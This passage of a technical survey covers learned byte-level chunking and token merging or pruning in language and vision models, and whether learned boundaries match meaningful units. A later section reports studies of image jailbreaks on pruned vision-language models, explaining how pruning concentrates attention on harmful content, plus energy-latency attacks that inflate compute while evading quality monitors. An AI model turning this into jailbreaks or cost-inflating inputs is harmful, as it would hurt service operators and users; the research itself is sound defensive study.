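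Kim also trained predictors to reproduce a subword tokeniser's boundaries, excluding boundaries that split a written character. With one byte of lookahead, switching from UTF-8 to UBE cut errors per 1,000 characters from 67.2 to 0.3 in Hindi, from 54.4 to 14.7 in Korean and from 159.9 to 103.5 in Chinese. Even with the whole next character visible, predictors using UBE still made about 89 errors per 1,000 characters in Chinese. Chinese tokens often span several characters, so the right boundary may depend on text further ahead, although larger predictors might also do better.

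Kim didn't train any language models, so the study doesn't show whether better boundaries lead to better text. The limit applies only to existing text. When Bolmo generates text, its decoder marks each boundary and needs no lookahead. The last byte of a prompt is existing text but has no next byte, and Kim notes that the released models never place a boundary there.

### Several bytes per step

In the H-Net example, four bytes still took four passes through the encoder and decoder. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* reduces the number of passes by adding a second output head that predicts several later bytes at once. Those bytes don't exist yet, so the head's inputs are copies of the latest chunk output. Its attention mask lets each position attend to itself, to earlier positions in its chunk and to the whole previous chunk.

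The model always keeps the byte from its ordinary head. It then accepts the extra guesses from left to right until one has a probability below a threshold, normally 0.9. If the ordinary head produces *t* and the guesses are *o* (0.98), *k* (0.95) and *e* (0.70), the model writes "tok" and guesses again from there. The boundary predictor reads these bytes only afterwards, so the accepted bytes can run past a point where a chunk should have ended.

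The experiments used a model with 373 million parameters and chunks of about three bytes. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 raised the share of accepted guesses from 50% to 57% and the speed by roughly 10%, but quality fell by about three points. In a sample of 100 steps, the model accepted an average of 3.05 of the six guesses per step.

A safer variant has another model check the guesses, which preserves that model's output quality. With a checker of the same size, this variant generated summaries and translations 2.1 to 2.3 times as fast as the checker alone. However, these experiments didn't use a key-value cache, so the gain in normal use could be smaller.

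### Merging an image that doesn't exist yet

The same constraint applies to image generators. A *diffusion model* turns random noise into a picture over many steps, and each step would take less computation with fewer vectors. But Token Merging chooses its groups by comparing the contents of a finished image, which doesn't exist when generation starts. The model therefore lacks the group sizes for the $\log s$ correction and the positions that each merged vector covers.

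*Variable-Length Tokenization via Learnable Global Merging for Diffusion Transformers* (Lee and Hong, 2026) groups positions the same way in every image. Each of 256 positions has a learned embedding, and a clustering algorithm groups the positions with the most similar embeddings to reach any target length. A straight-through estimator carries the gradient past the clustering, and an extra loss pushes the similarities between embeddings towards those between the actual image vectors. Each group's size and positions are therefore available to the generator in advance.

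Tests of the method's parts used ImageNet images of 256 × 256 pixels. The score measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| How the vectors merge | 32 vectors | 128 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each image, sizes and positions unknown | 5.34 | 4.89 |
| Fixed grouping, not learned | 5.24 | 4.27 |
| Fixed grouping, learned | 4.17 | 3.21 |
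| Fixed grouping, learned with the similarity loss | 3.19 | 2.79 |

The fixed grouping merges vectors that are almost as similar as those paired separately for each image. At 32 vectors, merged pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.669 with the fixed grouping and 0.707 with per-image pairing, compared with 0.142 for all pairs. A fixed meaning for each vector seems to help the generator more than the best possible grouping would.

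Fixed chunks work much worse in text, as the comparison of six-byte chunks with cuts at spaces showed. This is probably because Lee and Hong trained the network that produces the image vectors together with the grouping, so it could learn to put similar content in positions that merge, whereas a byte model can't rearrange the letters of a sentence to suit its chunks.

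## What learned boundaries correspond to

A subword tokeniser gets its units by counting pairs of symbols, so few people would treat those units as a discovery about language. Learned chunks raise higher hopes. Hwang and colleagues write that pictures of H-Net's boundaries show it finding "semantically coherent units without explicit supervision", and they count this as an advantage for interpretability. If they are right, researchers could use a trained model's chunks as a guide to the meaningful parts of a text. The argument runs like this:

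1. Nobody tells the model where to cut, so its boundaries come from learning to predict the next byte.
2. Training favours the boundaries that help prediction most.
3. The boundaries that help prediction most lie between meaningful units.
4. The boundaries of a trained model therefore show what the meaningful units are.

### H-Net's pictures

The one-stage H-Net cuts mostly at spaces, although its design includes no rule about them. In the two-stage model, the first stage cuts at spaces and after the first few letters of each word. The second stage produces longer runs, including whole words, the numbering "(ii)", and the phrases *such as* and *the backbone*. When Hwang and colleagues removed some of the spaces from the same passage, the one-stage model still often cut between the words. A fixed rule about spaces couldn't do that, so the boundaries depend on context.

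It is less clear what it means for *the backbone* to be a single unit. The vector that H-Net keeps for a chunk summarises the text up to the boundary byte, and the rest of the chunk comes after that byte. The picture therefore shows that the innermost network ran once for the whole phrase, but not that any vector represents the phrase.

The cuts between words without spaces also have a simpler explanation. H-Net scores each byte after reading it, and the first letter of a new word is hard to predict whether or not a space comes before it. An unexpected letter could change the encoder's vector enough to trigger a boundary, even if the model has learned only which letters tend to follow others.

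These examples come from one short English passage, and Hwang and colleagues don't report how often boundaries coincide with words across a larger sample. Their averages give a rough idea. Cutting at spaces and similar characters gives one boundary per 6.0 bytes, while the one-stage H-Net has one per 4.7 to 4.8 bytes. Even if H-Net cut everywhere the space rule does, at least a fifth of its boundaries would fall elsewhere.

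### The designer sets the average length

No one specifies the individual boundaries, but the designer influences how many there are by setting the target for the ratio loss. That target affects whether the chunks resemble word pieces, words or phrases.

Neitemeier and colleagues trained H-Nets with targets of 4, 5, 6 and 7 bytes per chunk, at equal compute per byte. With a ratio loss much stronger than the original, every model ended close to its target. Prediction kept improving as chunks grew beyond 4.6 bytes, the average length of a subword token on the same data, so the experiment provides no evidence that subword-sized units are a natural optimum.

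The schedule of the target also affects where boundaries fall. Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues kept the target at 5 bytes for the first 60% of training and then raised it steadily to 6.5, while their baseline H-Net had a fixed target of 6. (They also planned a 5% increase whenever the average loss fell below 0.05, but this probably never took effect, since the final loss was 0.760 bits per byte, or about 0.53 nats.) In their example text, the 1.3-billion-parameter baseline splits *checking* after "ch", joins the rest to the following *the*, and cuts *model* into three pieces. The model with the moving target keeps *checking* and *model* whole.

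Dang and colleagues conclude that their boundaries are more meaningful. But the two models have almost the same average chunk length (4.35 and 4.37 bytes) and loss (0.766 and 0.760 bits per byte). They still divide the same words very differently, so neither division can simply be a property of the text. In a smaller experiment, fixed targets of 7, 8 and 9 gave chunks of 5.1, 5.4 and 5.7 bytes, with a loss of about 0.828 each time.

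### Boundary enrichment

Pictures can't settle whether boundaries fall where they help prediction, so Neitemeier and colleagues introduced a measure called *boundary enrichment*, or $B$. Write $s_{t+1}$ for the surprisal of the next byte when the model has read byte $t$, and let $b_t$ be 1 if a chunk starts at byte $t$ and 0 otherwise. For a text of $T$ bytes,

$$B = \frac{\sum_t b_t\,s_{t+1}\,/\,\sum_t b_t}{\sum_t s_{t+1}\,/\,T}$$

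The numerator is the average surprisal of the bytes that the model predicts immediately after starting a chunk, when the main network has just produced a new output. The denominator is the average surprisal over all bytes. A value of 1 means that boundaries are no more common before hard-to-predict bytes than anywhere else.

Here is an example with invented surprisals, in which a dot marks a space:

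| Byte just read | · | c | a | t | · | s | a | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next byte | c | a | t | · | s | a | t | · |
| Surprisal in bits | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The overall average is 2.0 bits. If chunks start at the two spaces, the average at chunk starts is 4.5 bits, so $B$ is 2.25. If they start one byte later, at *c* and *s*, the average is 1.75 bits and $B$ is 0.88. Both versions have one chunk per word and would look equally sensible in a picture, but in the second the main network runs only after the model has already predicted the hardest letter of each word.

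A value above 1 could arise by chance, so Neitemeier and colleagues add a control. They slide the pattern of boundaries along the text, wrapping it round at the end, which keeps the number and spacing of the boundaries but breaks their connection with the content. In the example, the four possible shifts give 2.25, 0.88, 0.63 and 0.25. Their mean is 1 and standard deviation about 0.76, so the original pattern is only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. In the real experiments, every model with learned boundaries was more than 30 standard deviations above the mean.

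### Moving boundaries to hard bytes

Neitemeier and colleagues then changed H-Net so that its boundaries would fall before hard bytes. They call the result SOMBRERO. Its new loss term compares the boundary score $p_t$ with the probability $P_{t+1}$ that the model gave to the byte that actually came next:

$$\bigl(1 - \mathrm{stopgradient}(P_{t+1}) - p_t\bigr)^2$$

In the example, the model gives the *c* after the first space a probability of 1/32, so the loss pulls the score at that space towards 0.97. The model gives the space after *cat* a probability of 0.71, so the loss pulls the score at the *t* towards 0.29. The Byte Latent Transformer's entropy rule has a similar aim but uses a separate model, whereas SOMBRERO learns from its own predictions during the same training run.

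H-Net smooths the main network's outputs from chunk to chunk, using only the scores at boundaries. SOMBRERO first copies each output to all the bytes of its chunk and then smooths from byte to byte, so every byte's score affects the result. It also simplifies the method by replacing the cosine score with a linear one and dropping the weighting by confidence.

The models in the main comparison have about one billion parameters and were trained on 839 billion bytes of English, German, code and mathematics, with equal compute per byte. The larger versions have 2.2 billion parameters.

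| Model | Bits per byte | Boundary enrichment $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary every five bytes | 0.889 | 1.00 |
| H-Net | 0.670 | 1.19 |
| H-Net with the new boundary loss | 0.664 | 2.77 |
| H-Net with byte-level smoothing | 0.657 | 2.61 |
| SOMBRERO | 0.657 | 3.04 |
| H-Net, larger | 0.613 | 2.00 |
| SOMBRERO, larger | 0.613 | 3.13 |

H-Net's low score of 1.19 comes from the one-byte shift in the example. This H-Net tended to start chunks on the first letter of a word, while SOMBRERO started them on the space before it. In Hwang and colleagues' figures, H-Net cuts mostly at spaces, so the same basic design learned different boundaries in the two studies, which used different data, encoder depths and ratio loss strengths.

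From H-Net to SOMBRERO, the loss fell by 2% and $B$ more than doubled, but the intermediate versions make it doubtful that better boundaries improved the model. Byte-level smoothing accounts for almost all of the improvement in loss. When Neitemeier and colleagues added the boundary loss alone to H-Net, $B$ rose from 1.19 to 2.77, but the loss fell by less than 1%. That model has a higher $B$ than the one with byte-level smoothing but predicts worse.

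The largest improvement in the table, from fixed five-byte chunks to H-Net, came with almost no change in $B$. Content-dependent boundaries clearly help, but changes in $B$ account for little of the improvement.

At the larger size, H-Net and SOMBRERO have equal losses but very different boundaries. Their average accuracy on eight tests was 47.3% and 46.3% respectively. H-Net's own $B$ also rose with size, from 1.19 to 2.00, although no loss rewarded the increase. Neitemeier and colleagues suspect that stronger encoders and decoders make the main network less of a bottleneck, so the exact position of the boundaries matters less. On these results, training doesn't reliably place boundaries before the hardest bytes. Because two models can predict equally well with different boundaries, a model's quality is weak evidence that its units are the right ones.

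A high $B$ doesn't make a boundary meaningful either. In a string that repeats the digits 1 to 9, SOMBRERO stops starting chunks after a while, except where a 2 is missing. In a string of digit–letter pairs, where each digit determines its letter but the digits follow no pattern, both models run the main network before every digit, even though no amount of computation could predict it. SOMBRERO also starts a chunk at the second character of every example, whatever the character is.

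### Comparison with linguists' boundaries

Learned boundaries can be tested directly against those that linguists would draw. *H-Net++* (2025), a variant of H-Net for Persian, reports an F1 score of 73.8% against hand-marked boundaries between morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as stems and endings), compared with 68.4% for the original H-Net. F1 combines the share of the model's boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries that the model finds.

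Those figures are far above chance. If true and predicted boundaries each occurred at one byte in five, random placement would score 20%. But Persian spelling marks many morpheme boundaries with spaces or an invisible character called a zero-width non-joiner, so a model could score well by learning those marks. A rule that cuts only at those marks would be a better comparison than chance.

The model card *H-Net dynamic-chunking pilot models* reports the opposite result. It describes 31 small H-Nets that share their training data and compute budget but differ in the chunker's training objective. Their boundaries scored no better on morpheme F1 than random boundaries placed at the same rate. The researchers also tried to predict where the models would cut. When the predictor already used features of the computation, adding the true word and morpheme boundaries improved its score by at most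 0.001 in each of nine languages, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Two more results from these models are evidence against treating chunks as units of meaning. In all 36 combinations of language and random seed, the boundaries settled later than the prediction loss, so much of the models' learning happened before their chunks took shape. When the researchers replaced the internal vectors for a stretch of text with vectors from another input, the effect was not clearly larger if the stretch matched a chunk than if it cut across chunks.

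However, the models have only 22.5 million parameters and trained for 6,000 steps. At that size the main network lowers the loss by only about 0.07 bits per byte, so the training signal for placing boundaries well was weak. Since H-Net's boundaries changed with model size in the SOMBRERO experiments, the negative result may not hold for large models.

### Codons

DNA has no spaces or punctuation, so a model can't find its units from visible marks. Shah, Li and colleagues (*dnaHNet*, 2026) trained H-Nets on the genomes of bacteria and other single-celled organisms without a nucleus. Inside a gene, cells read DNA three letters at a time, and each group of three, called a *codon*, specifies one building block of a protein.

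In five stretches of one bacterium's genome, the first stage of the model kept 35.8% of the letters overall, but only 6.5% of the first letters in codons, compared with 42.6% of second letters and 58.4% of third letters. Shah and colleagues had set the first stage's target to three letters because codons have three, and the second stage's target to two because some neighbouring codons occur together more often than chance predicts. The paper's ICML abstract nevertheless describes such patterns as biological structures that the model discovers "without supervision".

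The target explains why there is about one boundary per codon, but not why the boundaries align with codons. A chunker that ignored codons would keep about 36% of the letters at each of the three codon positions, so the model must have learned where codons begin. This is stronger evidence of a real unit than any of the pictures of boundaries in English text.

Predictability could still be the underlying cause. The third letter of a codon can often change without altering the protein, which may make it hard to predict. A boundary at the second letter gives the model a new output just before that prediction, and a boundary at the third letter does the same for the start of the next codon.

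The second stage groups the first stage's chunks, and its pattern fits a map of the genome less well. It kept 81.3% of its inputs at the codons that start a gene, 74.6% between genes and 48.4% inside them. At the codons that end a gene it kept 51.7%, close to its overall average of 51.3%. If the second stage marked the edges of genes, it should have kept a clearly above-average share at the ends too.

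*DNACHUNKER*, a model of the human genome, also learns its own boundaries. It uses shorter chunks in regions with many functional elements and longer ones in repetitive DNA. In dnaHNet, however, the second stage makes longer chunks inside genes than between them. Both results would make sense if the models use longer chunks where DNA is easier to predict. Human DNA between genes is full of repeats, while bacterial DNA between genes is short and contains many sequences that regulate genes.

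### Changing boundaries without changing predictions

In *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, Haltiuk (2026) hypothesises that one could change a trained model's boundaries with almost no effect on its next-byte predictions, and vice versa. This would be a stronger form of the separation seen in SOMBRERO, but nobody has tested it yet.

The proposal uses Bolmo, whose decoder can output each byte either plain or with an end-of-chunk mark. Suppose the probabilities after *toke* are 0.5 for a marked *n*, 0.3 for a plain *n*, 0.05 for a marked *d* and 0.15 for a plain *d*. The language prediction is the sum of the two versions of each byte, which is 0.8 for *n* and 0.2 for *d*. The probability that the chunk ends with the next byte is the sum of the marked versions, 0.55. If *n* were instead 0.2 marked and 0.6 plain, the boundary probability would fall to 0.25 and the language prediction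 would stay the same.

Changing a boundary without changing the predictions is easy on paper for a single step. In a running model, however, a different boundary changes the inputs to the main network and so can change every later prediction. Haltiuk plans two experiments. The first would train one Bolmo model to copy another's next-byte predictions and check whether it keeps its own boundaries, using one minus F1 to measure how far they have moved. The second would retrain the boundaries while holding the predictions fixed. Haltiuk expects this to be hard because the boundaries determine how bytes combine into the vectors that the main network processes.

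## Reported effects on robustness, hallucination and safety

Bits per byte and average test accuracy measure a model's performance on ordinary input. A model that merges, drops or regroups its tokens could match a standard Transformer on both and still behave differently on misspelt text, images that carry harmful requests, or inputs designed to slow it down. Researchers have measured all three kinds of effect, but in most of these comparisons the models differ in more than their token sets, so a difference in behaviour doesn't by itself show that the varying token set caused it.

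### Noisy text

*Byte Latent Transformer* tests robustness on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage. The researchers corrupt the text in five ways: capitalising everything, capitalising everything and adding a space between characters, randomising capitalisation, deleting 10% of the characters, and repeating 20% of the characters up to four times.

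Hwang and colleagues ran the same test on their H-Nets, which had trained only on clean text. At the larger size, the two-stage H-Net averaged 40.9% over the five kinds of noise and the subword Transformer 32.3%. Since guessing scores 25%, they also compute a *robustness score*, the percentage of a model's above-chance accuracy that survives the noise:

$$\text{robustness score} = 100\cdot\frac{\text{accuracy with noise} - 0.25}{\text{accuracy without noise} - 0.25}$$

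H-Net scored 62.2% on the clean text, which is 37.2 points above chance. It kept about 15.9 of those points, for a score of 42.8. The subword model kept 7.3 of its 33.0 points above chance, for a score of 22.2.

About four fifths of H-Net's lead over the subword model comes from the two kinds of noise that change only capitalisation. On text entirely in capitals, H-Net scored 61.7%, close to its score on clean text, while the subword model fell to 43.0%. With deleted or repeated characters, H-Net led by only 4 to 5 points, and with spaced-out capitals both models scored about 31%. H-Net plausibly handles changes in capitalisation better because a capital letter and its lower-case counterpart differ by one fixed bit, so a byte model has only 26 pairs to learn, whereas a subword tokeniser splits a capitalised word into quite different pieces.

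The smaller models help to separate the possible causes, because Hwang and colleagues tested more designs at that size.

| Model (smaller size) | Clean accuracy | Average with noise | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword Transformer | 54.5% | 30.9% | 20.2 |
| Byte Transformer without chunks | 40.5% | 30.7% | 36.9 |
| Fixed chunks of six bytes | 54.7% | 36.1% | 37.3 |
| Space rule | 55.9% | 36.8% | 38.2 |
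| One learned stage | 55.5% | 36.4% | 37.2 |
| Two learned stages | 57.4% | 38.0% | 39.0 |

The byte Transformer without chunks does no better on noisy text than the subword model. Its robustness score is high only because its clean accuracy is so low, so the score alone can make a weak model look good. By this score, every byte model keeps 37% to 39% of its ability on noisy text, whether its chunks are fixed, learned or absent. That share seems to depend on reading bytes. Chunks mainly affect how well the model does on clean text, because they let a much larger network run on the same compute.

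Adaptive boundaries contribute little on this evidence. Fixed six-byte chunks already account for 5.2 points of the two-stage model's 7.1-point lead over the subword model, and one learned stage adds only 0.3. The second stage adds more, but it also raised clean accuracy by about as much, so the two-stage model may just be better overall. The larger size had no fixed-chunk model, and the space rule (39.8%) beat one learned stage (38.6%).

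BLT shows a similar advantage at 8 billion parameters. Its reported average on noisy HellaSwag is 64.3% (though its five separate scores average 65.1%), compared with 56.9% for a subword model trained on the same data. On clean text, the two were within two points of each other. Llama 3.1, a subword model with 16 times as much training data, also reached 64.3% on the noisy version, so more data can make up for the tokeniser on this test. *Byte Latent Transformer* compares its boundary rules only on clean tasks, so it does not show whether entropy boundaries help with noise.

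### Spelling and rare scripts

On the CUTE test of word manipulation, BLT averaged 54.1% and the subword model trained on the same data averaged 27.5%. BLT's lead was largest in spelling out a word (99.9% against 1.1%) and replacing one letter with another (48.7% against 0.4%). The two were nearly equal at inserting a letter (7.6% against 7.5%), so having the letters in the input evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can manipulate them. The subword model was clearly better at deleting a word from a sentence (75.5% against 56.1%).

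Some of the subword models' scores are implausibly low. Llama 3.1 scored 0.0% on choosing which of two words is closer in spelling to a third, where guessing should give about 50%. It probably answered in a form that the scoring didn't accept, and the paper acknowledges that subword models might do better with other prompts.

BLT also translated better than the subword model from languages that are rare in its training data. Across 27 languages, it averaged 14.0 BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) when translating into English, against 12.1 for the subword model. It scored 12.7 against 4.7 on Bengali, and 7.4 against 1.7 on Georgian. When translating from English, BLT's average gain was only half a point, and it did worse than the subword model into Vietnamese and Thai.

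### Jailbreaks and pruned images

A vision-language model turns a picture into several hundred vectors and processes them together with the text. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Vision-language models are particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks when the harmful content is in the picture. Two studies from 2026 measured how pruning image vectors affects this vulnerability, and their titles suggest opposite results.

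Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* that the usual pruning methods make safety worse. They tested the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B on three sets of jailbreak prompts, MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV. In the table, the attack success rate is the share of prompts that got an unsafe answer, and the general score is the average of four tests of ordinary ability.

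| Treatment of the image | Vectors removed | Attack success rate | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 54.0% | 64.5 |
| Random pruning | 75% | 52.7% | 63.0 |
| Six methods that prune by importance | 75% | 59.8% to 63.2% | 61.1 to 64.3 |
| LLaVA-MQT | 99.3% | 46.8% | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-Mini | 99.8% | 32.0% | 64.6 |

The six methods keep the image vectors that receive the most attention, either from the text or from other image vectors. LLaVA-MQT and LLaVA-Mini instead use *query-based compression*, in which a few learned queries attend to the whole image and only their outputs go to the language model. This reduces 576 image vectors to about four in LLaVA-MQT and one in LLaVA-Mini.

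Wang and colleagues explain the rise with the softmax. Write $S$ for the total of the exponentiated scores of the image vectors that carry harmful content, and $N$ for the total of the rest. The harmful share of attention within the image is then

$$\rho = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

With $S = 1$ and $N = 3$, the share is 0.25. If pruning deletes two thirds of the background and none of the harmful content, $N$ falls to 1 and the share doubles to 0.5. Random pruning shrinks $S$ and $N$ in proportion and leaves the share about the same. Token Merging corrects for such shifts in the share with its $\log s$ term. Pruning has no such correction, so the remaining vectors receive the attention that would have gone to the deleted ones.

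The random-pruning results fit this account well. On MM-SafetyBench, the attack success rate was 59.4% without pruning, and 60.1%, 58.3% and 55.6% after 50%, 70% and 80% of the vectors were deleted at random. Having fewer vectors therefore doesn't by itself raise the risk.

The other evidence is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues report that removing background regions raises the success rate to 65.87% and leaves accuracy on science questions at 69.46%. Both figures match, to the second decimal, their results for TRIM, one of the six pruning methods, so this is probably not a separate experiment. All six methods concentrate attention more than the original model does, but among the six, concentration is only loosely related to the success rate. FasterVLM, for example, has the highest success rate but the second most evenly spread attention.

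They also artificially flattened TRIM's attention over the image, and the success rate fell from 65% to 58%. But accuracy on science questions varied between 60% and 69% over the same range, so the change may have affected ability as well as safety.

The proposed remedy gives another hint about the cause. It replaces the lowest-scoring tenth of the kept vectors with randomly chosen deleted ones, then moves 60% of the attention on ten suspect vectors to the restored ones. Together, these steps lowered TRIM's average attack success rate from 62.3% to 50.2%, below that of the unpruned model, with almost no loss of speed. On MM-SafetyBench, restoring vectors alone lowered the rate only from 65.9% to 63.9%, while moving attention alone lowered it to 53.6%. The remedy therefore works mostly by shifting attention, and restoring deleted vectors contributes little.

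The low attack success rates of the two query-based models may have little to do with the number of vectors. Both were trained separately, and the study includes no uncompressed version of either trained in the same way. An irrelevant but harmless answer also counts as a failed attack, so a model that processes images poorly looks safer. This is presumably why randomly deleting 99% of the vectors lowered the success rate to 34.9%. Poor image processing can't explain LLaVA-Mini's result, since its general score matches the original model's, but it may contribute to LLaVA-MQT's.

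### The opposite result

Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, reported that pruning image vectors can make multimodal language models safer. They assume that vectors poorly aligned with the text confuse the language model. At one chosen layer, their method measures how strongly the last half of the text tokens attend to each image vector, then deletes the 25%, 50% or 75% of those vectors that receive the least attention.

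They compared it with four existing compression methods on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model refused, so a higher percentage is safer.

| Method | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 19.0 | 8.5 | 33.7 |
| FastV | 0.0 | 29.8 | 38.2 |
| PDrop | 4.5 | 20.2 | 38.6 |
| Average pooling | 16.3 | 8.1 | 34.9 |
| VTW | 5.3 | 26.4 | 33.8 |
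| Method of Gu, Cui and colleagues | 31.5 | 30.0 | 39.5 |

On LLaVA-OneVision-7B, their method raised the average refusal rate from 15.5% to 24.4%. A second measure, in which another model judges each answer, also improved on both models. Answers that are harmless only because they misunderstand the request receive no credit, so this measure is stricter than the attack success rate of Wang and colleagues.

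The title claims more than the table supports, since only the new method helps on all three benchmarks. The two studies largely agree on SafeBench, which consists of FigStep's prompts. All four existing methods made Qwen refuse less often, and the importance-based methods in Wang and colleagues' study raised the attack success rate on the same prompts from 51.6% to between 57% and 63%. The studies disagree on MM-SafetyBench. All four existing methods raised refusals somewhat on both models that Gu, Cui and colleagues tested, but five importance-based methods in Wang and colleagues' study raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 by 6 to 13 points. The studies used different models and different pruning methods, so their results can't show which of the two accounts for the difference.

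The new method is harder to reconcile with the softmax explanation. It deletes the image vectors that the text attends to least, which are largely the same background vectors that Wang and colleagues regard as a buffer against harmful content. By their account, deleting these vectors should have reduced refusals.

The effect of pruning on safety may depend partly on the layer where it happens. FastV normally prunes after layer 2, and with that setting Qwen refused none of the SafeBench requests. When Gu, Cui and colleagues applied the same scoring rule at layers 13 and 17 of 28, Qwen refused 29.5%. By the middle layers, the text vectors may already have absorbed information from the background, so deleting background tokens there may do less harm. Wang and colleagues varied how much they pruned but not the layer.

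The best layer varies with the model and benchmark, though. Gu, Cui and colleagues chose it separately for each benchmark by searching on 30% of its data. For Qwen, this gave layer 13 on SafeBench, 11 on MM-SafetyBench and 2 on HADES, and for LLaVA-OneVision it gave layers 3 to 5. With layer 14 fixed in advance, Qwen's refusal rate on SafeBench was still 30.5%, but on MM-SafetyBench the gain over no compression shrank from 6 points to 2.

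Even at its best, the pruned Qwen refused fewer than a third of the SafeBench requests. With AdaShield, a prompt-based defence, the refusal rate was 72.0% without pruning and 93.8% with it. Pruning gave only partial protection against attackers who knew the pruning rule. When they optimised an image against the full pruned model, with no limit on how much they could alter the image, 32% of attacks succeeded. The success rate was 14% when they ignored the pruning and 66% when the model was not pruned.

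### Hallucination

A vision-language model *hallucinates* when it describes something that isn't in the picture. *SeeMe* (2026) treats surplus image vectors as one cause. At a middle layer (14 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5), it keeps about 28 of the 576 image vectors, the 5% that receive the most attention from the text. It then adds 54 new vectors, each a blend of an original image vector and a similar one, again chosen by attention from the text.

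The gains are small. Across four models, accuracy rose by 0 to 1.2 points on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if particular objects are in a picture, and by 0.1 to 2.0 points on AMBER, a broader hallucination test.

The effect of pruning also depends on the layer where it happens. With pruning alone at layers 12 to 14, LLaVA-1.5 scored above its baseline of 1,492 on the perception part of MME, a general test. Pruning at earlier or later layers gave less stable results. At layer 10, the model scored 1,496 with half the vectors kept, 1,411 with a tenth and 1,325 with a twentieth. Adding the blended vectors raised the last score to 1,478, which recovered most of the loss but was still below the baseline. The layer comparison used the same benchmark as the main results, which may make the chosen settings look better than they are.

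Gu, Cui and colleagues also found mixed effects. With pruning, the share of Qwen's captions that mention an object not in the picture fell from 23.4% to 15.4%. On HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading pictures, Qwen's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 60.5%, about five more correct answers in 666, while LLaVA-OneVision's fell by a point. VTW, which removes all image vectors from some layer onwards, had the lowest share of such captions (14.6%) but also the lowest accuracy on HallusionBench (43.5%). A model that sees less may name fewer objects, so the caption measure doesn't show whether its captions are more accurate or only more cautious. Removing 75% of the vectors also lowered Qwen's score on OCRBench, which tests reading text in pictures, from 861 to 753 out of 1,000.

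The softmax argument of Wang and colleagues would also fit some of these improvements. If pruning concentrates attention on the most prominent part of an image, the model can more easily answer questions about an object there correctly. It also becomes more likely to follow a harmful instruction when that is the prominent part, and Wang and colleagues describe image jailbreaks as a form of visual instruction following. Fewer hallucinations and more successful jailbreaks could therefore have the same cause, though neither study tested both on the same model with the same pruning.

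### Inputs that raise the cost

The compute a standard Transformer uses on a prompt depends only on the prompt's length. If the number of vectors a layer processes also depends on the content, someone can choose content that increases the compute. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, trace such attacks to work published in 2021. Since then, researchers have constructed inputs that prevent networks from stopping early and inputs that make image Transformers keep patches they would normally prune.

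Such an attack may leave the answer unchanged. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that a monitor that checks only answer quality can therefore miss it. A single input of ordinary size can trigger the extra work, so the attacker doesn't need to send many requests.

Some designs fix the number of vectors, so an input can change which vectors they keep but not how many. Token Merging removes a set number per layer, Mixture-of-Depths processes a set number in each routed layer, and ByteFlow keeps a set number of bytes. H-Net, BLT and MrT5 fix only a threshold, so the number of vectors depends on how many bytes in the input pass it.

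An input that defeats pruning of an ordinary token sequence makes a model do about as much computation as it would without pruning. The worst case is also more severe for a byte model that groups bytes into chunks, because its full sequence is several times longer than a subword model's. The one-stage H-Net normally starts a chunk about every 4.8 bytes. If every byte started one, the main network would process 4.8 times as many chunks and make about 23 times as many attention comparisons. These figures are calculated upper limits. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list no attacks on byte models with chunks.

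Computation can increase even without an attacker, as it did when BLT's entropy model cut Chinese text into very short chunks in experiments by Dolga and colleagues. Noisy text is harder to predict, so it probably produces more chunks too. If so, some of BLT's robustness comes from extra computation, but the scores were published without chunk counts for the corrupted text.

Gu, Gao and colleagues recommend a *work budget*, a limit on how much a computationally heavy stage may process. The limit has to apply to the stage's input, because a cap on its output would take effect only after the work is done. For a chunking model, this would mean a maximum number of chunks per stretch of text. Whether extra computation harms the service around a model depends, for instance, on how much spare time the service has before a deadline, whether requests queue behind each other, and what happens when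 an answer arrives late.

Gu, Gao and colleagues say that computation budgets also make models less useful and less fair. In a byte model, the texts that reach the limit first would often be legitimate ones in scripts the boundary predictor handles badly, and these would then get less computation than they need.

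## How Transformers with fixed tokens already form larger units

In an ordinary language model, each position belongs to the same token at every layer, but its vector changes as attention adds information from earlier positions. Llama 2's tokeniser, for example, splits *northeastern* into "·n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and none of these pieces means *north* or *east*. The early layers combine the pieces of such a word into one vector at its last piece, which researchers call *detokenisation*. The amount of detokenisation in a model without chunking is the baseline for judging the units that chunking models form.

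### The whole word at its last piece

With a causal mask, a word's last token is the first position with access to the whole word. In "northeastern", for example, the token "he" can't attend to "astern" because "astern" comes later.

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that Llama 2 7B combines the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole word. The researchers randomly split words that the model normally represents by one token into two to five pieces. At each layer, they found the vocabulary entry closest to the vector at the last piece. Around layer 15, it was the original word in more than 80% of cases.

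In one experiment on words that have no token of their own, researchers inserted the vector of the word's last piece into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of these words, no layer's vector worked. Either the model never forms a single vector for them or this method failed to detect it.

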